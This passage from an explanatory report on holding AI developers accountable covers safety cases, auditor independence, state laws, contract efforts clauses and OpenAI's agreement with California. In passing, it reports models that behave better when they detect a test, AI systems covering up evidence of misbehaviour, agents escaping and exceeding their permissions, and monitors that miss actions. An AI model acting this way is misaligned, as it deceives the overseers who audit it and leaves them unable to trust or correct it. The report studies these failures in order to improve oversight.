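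They suggest that whoever makes the decision should also justify their claim to understand it. That person would have to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, revise it when the facts change, and list what he or she does not understand. The safety case should identify its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. One simplification might be that a monitor sees everything an agent does, which METR and Redwood Research found was not always true at OpenAI.

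Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. They designed tests of understanding but did not give them to a decision maker, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish understanding from rehearsed answers. They point out that developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the underlying model. A business that builds on the model therefore has to argue that its own product is safe without knowing the developer's full argument.

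In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before further reinforcement learning. Such documentation would cover dangers that arise before release, as in the Hugging Face attack. But if nobody outside the company can reject the document, the developer still decides alone whether to proceed, and the document serves mainly as a record for later investigators.

### Laws and pledges

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Because these audits cover compliance, they will mainly check whether a developer followed procedure and whether any particular safeguards named in its plan exist. A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily.

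Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. The original version of SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone sued it for injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a strong reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would have made auditors easier to hold to account, but would not have required frontier developers to hire one.

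The only federal measure is a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluations, and a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, and OpenAI has separately promised to bring in evaluators as Anthropic has done, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

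### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

An auditor that displeases its client may lose the next contract. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors whom factories chose and paid to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Other factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.

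Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. From Level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one has done for American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

METR avoids part of the problem because it relies mainly on donations rather than fees, and in August 2026 it announced about $71m in new funding commitments. But Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers, so even a donor-funded reviewer can lose its access. The Gujarat results suggest that a regulator should assign the auditors, but none of the American schemes provides for this yet.

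### Secrecy

Readers usually cannot check a reviewer's conclusions because much of the evidence is confidential. Companies have some reason to be cautious about sharing it. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A reviewer can tell readers how much the company withheld and whether its reasons were good, as METR has done. Anthropic also shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. These arrangements reduce the need to trust the company, but readers must then trust the reviewer or the staff.

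AI reviewers might help, since they could read secret material without taking it outside the company. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal messages and documents and had it review part of the August Risk Report. Clubic reports that this took 24 minutes. The model's review described the section as honest overall but one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. The criticism may be useful to Anthropic, but outsiders have little reason to treat a model as independent of the company that trained it.

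### Models that recognise a test

An audit can mislead if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues want Level 2 auditors to look inside the model for signs that it is hiding abilities. Auditors can also study records of ordinary use, where the model has fewer clues that someone is evaluating it.

Those records have to be trustworthy. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. No current audit can rule out that a model is deceiving both its testers and its monitors. This is less of a problem for a simple filter that runs separately from the model, because the filter handles an auditor's request the same way as any other.

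### Effort staged for the audit

A company that knows when auditors are coming can reassign staff, finish overdue tests and show them its best-protected system. Even an honest company may forget to mention weak spots. Suppose a developer offers its model through 20 routes and a filter is off on one of them. Auditors who check four routes at random have a 20% chance of finding the fault, but they have none if the company supplies the list and leaves out that route.

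Surprise visits, private interviews and continuous monitoring make it harder for a company to stage what auditors see. Continuous monitoring compares the audited system with the one in use and alerts auditors to changes. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days. These measures work well against a company that changes its behavior for a visit, but a company willing to hide whole systems could still deceive a Level 2 audit.

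### What an auditor could check today

Suppose the company in the invented example says it has installed Fixes A and B, so that its agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 20,000 tasks, and has rejected Fix C as too expensive.

Auditors could now routinely check only whether a developer followed its procedures. They would read the test records, confirm that the right people reviewed them before release, and ask staff whether the documents match what happened. This would require the developer's cooperation and confidential access, but no new science.

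Auditors who can inspect the system could confirm that the version customers use contains both fixes, but they would need a complete list of the places where the agent runs.

Outsiders can test whether fixes work against frequent faults. If the company had secretly left out Fix B, the agent would commit unauthorised acts at a rate of 1 in 5,000 tasks. A test of 60,000 tasks that allowed up to six such acts would expose the missing fix about 95% of the time, and an agent with both fixes would pass about 97% of the time. The same method cannot show that the $20bn disaster is rare enough. For dangers like that, auditors can find weaknesses, as METR has done, but cannot certify that none remain.

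Nobody can yet reliably check a developer's reasons. To judge whether Fix C really costs $40m, the auditors would have to know what similar work costs at other developers. They would also need a rule for how much a developer must spend to prevent a given amount of harm, and no American law sets one for AI. Embedded evaluators can read the company's estimates and question the people who made them, so they can say whether its reasons are honest and consistent. Without a spending rule, though, whether those reasons are good enough remains a matter of opinion.

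## Safety duties in contracts

A contract can set the spending rule that auditors lack. For example, a hospital that buys an AI agent can make the developer promise to repair a known fault before delivery. Developers rarely guarantee a repair that nobody has managed before, so lawyers often write a weaker promise, called an *efforts clause*, which obliges a party to try. This is a duty of conduct, and companies have fought expensive lawsuits over how hard they had to try.

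### Efforts and endeavours

American lawyers who draft contracts usually rank the common phrases from strongest to weakest:

- *Best efforts*: do nearly everything in your power.
- *Reasonable best efforts*: do a great deal, but nothing extreme.
- *Reasonable efforts*: do what is sensible in the circumstances.
- *Commercially reasonable efforts*: do what is sensible without harming your own business.

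Many American courts see little difference between the various types of efforts clause. The most influential rulings come from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Delaware law treats an efforts clause as a duty to act, but what the duty requires depends on context and judges sometimes struggle to apply it, according to *Chancery Declines to Dismiss Claim*, a note by the law firm Morris James.

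In *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017), one pipeline company had agreed to buy another and regretted it when energy prices fell. The deal could not close unless the buyer's tax lawyers gave a favourable opinion, and they declined. The buyer had promised commercially reasonable efforts to get the opinion and reasonable best efforts to complete the merger. Delaware's Supreme Court read both phrases as requiring the buyer to actively take all reasonable steps. The court added that a party in breach must prove that its breach did not materially contribute to the deal's failure. The buyer still won, because its conduct had not affected the lawyers' decision.

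In the invented example, Fix B halves the chance of the $20bn disaster, so a victim suing in negligence could not show that the lack of that fix probably caused it. If the company had promised a customer that it would make Fix B, and a court extended the *Williams* rule on proof to that promise, the company would have to show that the missing fix made no difference. But *Williams* concerned a condition for closing a merger, and a court might confine the rule to such cases.

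In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), Akorn, a maker of generic drugs, had agreed to sell itself to Fresenius and promised commercially reasonable efforts to run its business normally until the sale closed. Its own consultants had already found serious flaws in how it protected laboratory data, but Akorn cancelled audits, left many of the flaws in place and sent false data to the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial judge noted the drafters' ranking but followed *Williams* and asked whether Akorn had taken all reasonable steps. He found that it had not and allowed Fresenius to cancel the purchase. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds.

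English lawyers write "endeavours" instead of "efforts", and English courts take the ranking more seriously. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the High Court suggested that *reasonable endeavours* may oblige a party to try only one sensible course, while *best endeavours* obliges it to try all of them. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that Blackpool Airport had to open outside its normal hours, even at a loss, because it had promised best endeavours to promote the airline Jet2's low-cost flights.

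### Judging effort by what similar firms would do

Some contracts define the required effort more precisely. The contract in *Himawan v. Cephalon* defined it by reference to the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" as the buyer. Cephalon had bought a small drug company, Ception, for $250m and promised up to $400m more if regulators approved its one drug for two diseases. The drug succeeded against a type of asthma, which earned Ception's former shareholders $200m, but it did badly in a trial against an inflammation of the gullet. The FDA rejected three proposals for rescuing that second programme, and Cephalon ended it in 2011 after spending more than $7.5m.

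The shareholders pointed to larger companies, such as Sanofi and Regeneron, that had continued development and won approval for a different drug. In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2024) found this kind of comparison "unworkable" because no other company faced the same conditions. He asked instead whether a reasonable company with the same resources and risks would have continued in its own self-interest. Such a company could count every cost, including the payments it would owe the shareholders if it succeeded. He ruled that Cephalon had met this standard, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in a two-page order (*Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, 2025).

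The shareholders had objected that this reading gave them little protection, since it forbade only what a sensible buyer would not want to do anyway. Glasscock replied that they had been free to bargain for more. He also distinguished *Williams*, where the parties had promised to complete a deal, from a contract that gave the buyer full discretion over a product it already owned.

Courts can still find a breach of a standard based on a hypothetical company. The law firm Sidley compares *Himawan* with another drug case, against Alexion, whose contract also promised the sellers large milestone payments. The trial judge found that Alexion had breached the contract.

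Self-interest, however, is a poor standard for AI faults that mainly hurt outsiders. Suppose the company in the invented example promises a customer the kind of effort that *Himawan* describes. If only one victim in 20 sues and wins, a self-interested company would leave out even Fix A, unless the fix brought in enough extra business to cover its cost.

### Judging effort by the firm's own practice

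Johnson & Johnson (J&J) made a more demanding promise when it bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. J&J paid $3.4bn and agreed to pay up to $2.35bn more if the robots reached ten milestones, most of them FDA clearances. The contract required J&J to give the robots the effort it usually gave its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, records that both sides knew of only one such product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. The Velys team had worked to aggressive deadlines, with cash rewards for quick clearances.

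J&J treated Auris's main robot differently. Within days of buying Auris, it set up a contest between that robot and a rival J&J project, which took more than 80 Auris staff away from the planned work. The Auris robot won, but J&J then merged the two projects, despite predicting in its own documents that this would cause a year's delay. The robots reached none of the milestones. The trial judge held that the contest alone breached the promise.

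The contract also listed ten factors that J&J could take into account, including profitability and competition. J&J argued that these factors justified its decisions. The Supreme Court disagreed because, on that reading, the factors would "swallow" the promise to treat the robots as a priority (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*). The court reversed part of the award, and the final judgment was about $811m, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that acted for the sellers.

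A customer could borrow this approach by requiring a developer to treat a safety fault as urgently as its own most serious security flaws. The developer's internal records would show its usual response, such as how many engineers it assigns and how quickly they must finish, so nobody would have to guess what a hypothetical company would do. But the approach depends on the developer already handling serious security flaws well. A company that neglects them could neglect safety faults too without breaching the contract, and a start-up may have no usual practice to use as a comparison.

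### Writing a promise to fix a fault

The wording largely decides which fixes the company in the invented example would owe its customer.

| Promise | What a court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts of a similar company, as in *Himawan* | Would the fix serve a reasonable company's own interests? | Fix A only if it earns or saves the company more than $1m |
| All reasonable steps, as in *Williams* | Did the company leave out a reasonable step? | Fix A; Fix B is arguable |
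| Its usual effort for priority faults, as in the J&J case | What has it done about faults it considered urgent? | Whatever matches its record |
| A set result: at most six unauthorised acts in 60,000 agreed test tasks | Did the agent pass? | Fixes A and B |

A promise to achieve a set result is the easiest to enforce, but a developer will accept it only if it is confident that it can make the repair. If it isn't, the parties can combine an efforts clause with interim limits, such as keeping the agent away from payment systems until it passes the test.

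The J&J case also shows the risk of tying a promise to a named test. The contract promised $400m if the main robot got its first clearance through the FDA's usual route for devices that resemble existing ones. The FDA then required a different route. The trial judge treated approval by the new route as equivalent, relying on the duty of good faith that Delaware law implies in every contract. The Supreme Court reversed because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. AI tests go out of date much faster than FDA procedures, so a contract that names one should specify who chooses its replacement. J&J's other promises remained binding, and a developer likewise should not assume that one setback releases it from its other duties.

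Silence about a known problem also cost J&J money. Its chief executive described one $100m milestone as almost certain ten days after J&J's deal team learned that a patient had died in a study of the device involved and that the FDA was investigating. The courts found fraud, and a clause limiting the sellers' remedies did not protect J&J. Holmes and colleagues explain that only a clear statement by the sellers that they had not relied on assurances outside the contract would have done so. A developer that calls its agent safe in a sales meeting, while holding test results that show otherwise, runs a similar risk.

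### OpenAI's agreement with California

Contracts can also bind a developer to a government. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets in the state and could have opposed the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed that October, set out the terms on which he would not object. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. Three paragraphs of the California agreement deal with decisions about known shortfalls.

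Paragraph 8 requires the corporation's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Read literally, this is stricter than the Hand formula or ALARP, which both count the developer's costs. But the mission also needs money, so a director could argue that a long delay would leave OpenAI too poor to influence how AI develops. This resembles Anthropic's argument about staying near the frontier of AI development. The paragraph also covers only directors, while employees make most decisions about tests and restarts.

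*Paragraph 9.* A separate contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. As in the J&J case, the company's past conduct helps define the duty, but here outsiders know little about it. OpenAI must give the contract to the Attorney General and had not published it by September 2026.

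*Paragraph 11.* The committee can require mitigations, including halting a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. It can therefore act on serious faults that capability thresholds miss.

The agreement allows the committee to require mitigations but does not oblige it to. Paragraph 11 does not specify how safe a model must be, when the committee must act or which test results it must see. The committee's chair receives whatever the corporation's board regularly gets, plus any further safety information shared with that board, but a warning that staff never pass upwards will not reach him. However, the committee members owe duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit and its mission, so they could not properly ignore a grave danger they knew about.

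Only the parties can readily enforce the agreement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement can end only if both sides agree in writing. It sets no penalties, so if OpenAI broke the agreement, the state would probably ask the court to order it to comply. The state could also argue that its promise not to object no longer holds, because that promise depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told it. A person injured by an OpenAI model would find it very hard to sue under the agreement. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to let residents of East Los Angeles enforce contracts in which companies had promised the federal government that they would train and hire people like them.

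### Has OpenAI kept the agreement?

Critics doubted from the start that the committee would be independent. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted it to be free of profit incentives, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in having the same people on both boards. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the committee was meant to play a fairly active role under the deal, but that much would depend on its members.

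The most detailed review comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose authors include Nathan Calvin of Encode. In September, it rated OpenAI on each commitment.

| Commitment | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's charter, but the Hugging Face attack and other incidents cast doubt on it |
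| The committee has an approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| The committee can halt a release | Compliant | Its chair testified that it has delayed models |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | To be determined | OpenAI had named nobody, and its two newest directors sit on both boards |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays, had caused others by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. This is the best evidence that the power in paragraph 11 is real. The public still does not know which formal requests led to which changes, or whether the committee had learned of the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose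 members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

The evidence for a breach of paragraph 8 is weaker. A serious incident shows that something went wrong, but the state would need board papers or testimony about the directors' discussions to prove that they put profit before the mission.

California's lawsuit over the attack may not settle the matter, because the state is not suing under the agreement. The agreement preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so OpenAI cannot use it as a defense. The state did not rely on the agreement, possibly because its terms mostly cover who decides and what they consider, while the complaint is about what OpenAI did.

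### What ordinary customers get

Most customers accept a developer's standard terms, though large customers can negotiate their own. OpenAI and Anthropic promised little about safety in their 2025 business terms.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | The service and its outputs come "as is" |
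| Usual limit on liability | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Claims the developer will cover | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | The same, including claims about authorised outputs |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those arising from its own applications, its inputs or its misuse | Those arising from its inputs or its misuse |

Neither set of terms contained a general promise to tell customers about known safety faults or to repair them by a certain date. A customer could rely on OpenAI's warranty if the documentation stated that an agent stayed within its permissions and tests had shown that it didn't. But a developer that documents the fault would not breach the warranty, so the clause works more like a duty to disclose faults than a duty to fix them.

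The limit on liability further weakens any promise. If a customer pays $50,000 a year for the agent and it destroys records worth $2m, the customer can normally recover no more than $50,000. OpenAI's consumer terms set the limit at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is higher. But in 2025 California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, so a limit might fail if a developer deliberately caused harm. The limit would probably still apply if the developer knew about a fault but underestimated it.

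Indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's claims, are also narrow. A developer's promise to cover copyright claims does not protect its customers if the agent damages a stranger's files. OpenAI's terms might make the customer pay for that damage if the stranger's claim arises from an application the customer built. The stranger can still sue OpenAI, because an indemnity only determines which company ultimately pays.

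### What public buyers can ask for

Governments buy enough software to set their own contract terms. In March 2025, a group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Public bodies are not required to use them.

The high-risk version follows the AI Act. The supplier must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take suitable measures against them, and test the system before delivery. The remaining risk must be one that can reasonably be considered acceptable. The buyer can also audit the supplier's compliance. A supplier that knows of a serious fault therefore cannot rely on an "as is" clause as a developer can with an ordinary customer.

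The clauses leave payment, liability and several other subjects to the parties, so a supplier could accept every safety duty and still negotiate a very low limit on damages. The parties could also disagree about what "acceptable" means unless the buyer adds a figure. A public body buying the agent in the invented example could specify the test of 60,000 tasks and refuse delivery if the agent failed. The developer would then lose the sale, which may matter more to it than a later claim for damages.

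### Contract, statute and tort

| | State disclosure laws | Tort | Customer contract | OpenAI's agreement with California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is owed the duty? | The public, through the state | Anyone foreseeably at risk | The customer | The state |
| Who sets its level? | Mostly the developer, in its own plan | A court, after the harm | The parties, often the developer alone | The parties, then the safety committee case by case |
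| Who can sue? | The Attorney General | The injured person | The customer | The Attorney General or OpenAI |
| Are injured outsiders protected? | They get information but no compensation | Yes, if they can prove their case | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |

Contracts are the most precise of these tools because a customer can specify the fault, the test and the deadline before anyone gets hurt. But customers negotiate in their own interest. In the invented example, outsiders bear all the harm, so a customer has little reason to pay more for an agent with Fix B unless it expects those outsiders to sue it.

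A customer's contract can still help an outsider in court. If the developer promised in writing to repair a fault, someone suing it for negligence could use the promise as evidence that the developer knew about the fault and thought it could be repaired. The parties can also give outsiders rights directly, because English law has since 1999 let someone who did not sign a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. A hospital could use such a term to let patients claim from the developer when the developer's agent mishandles their records. However, the hospital would have to persuade the developer to accept an open-ended group of claimants, and English commercial contracts commonly exclude such rights.
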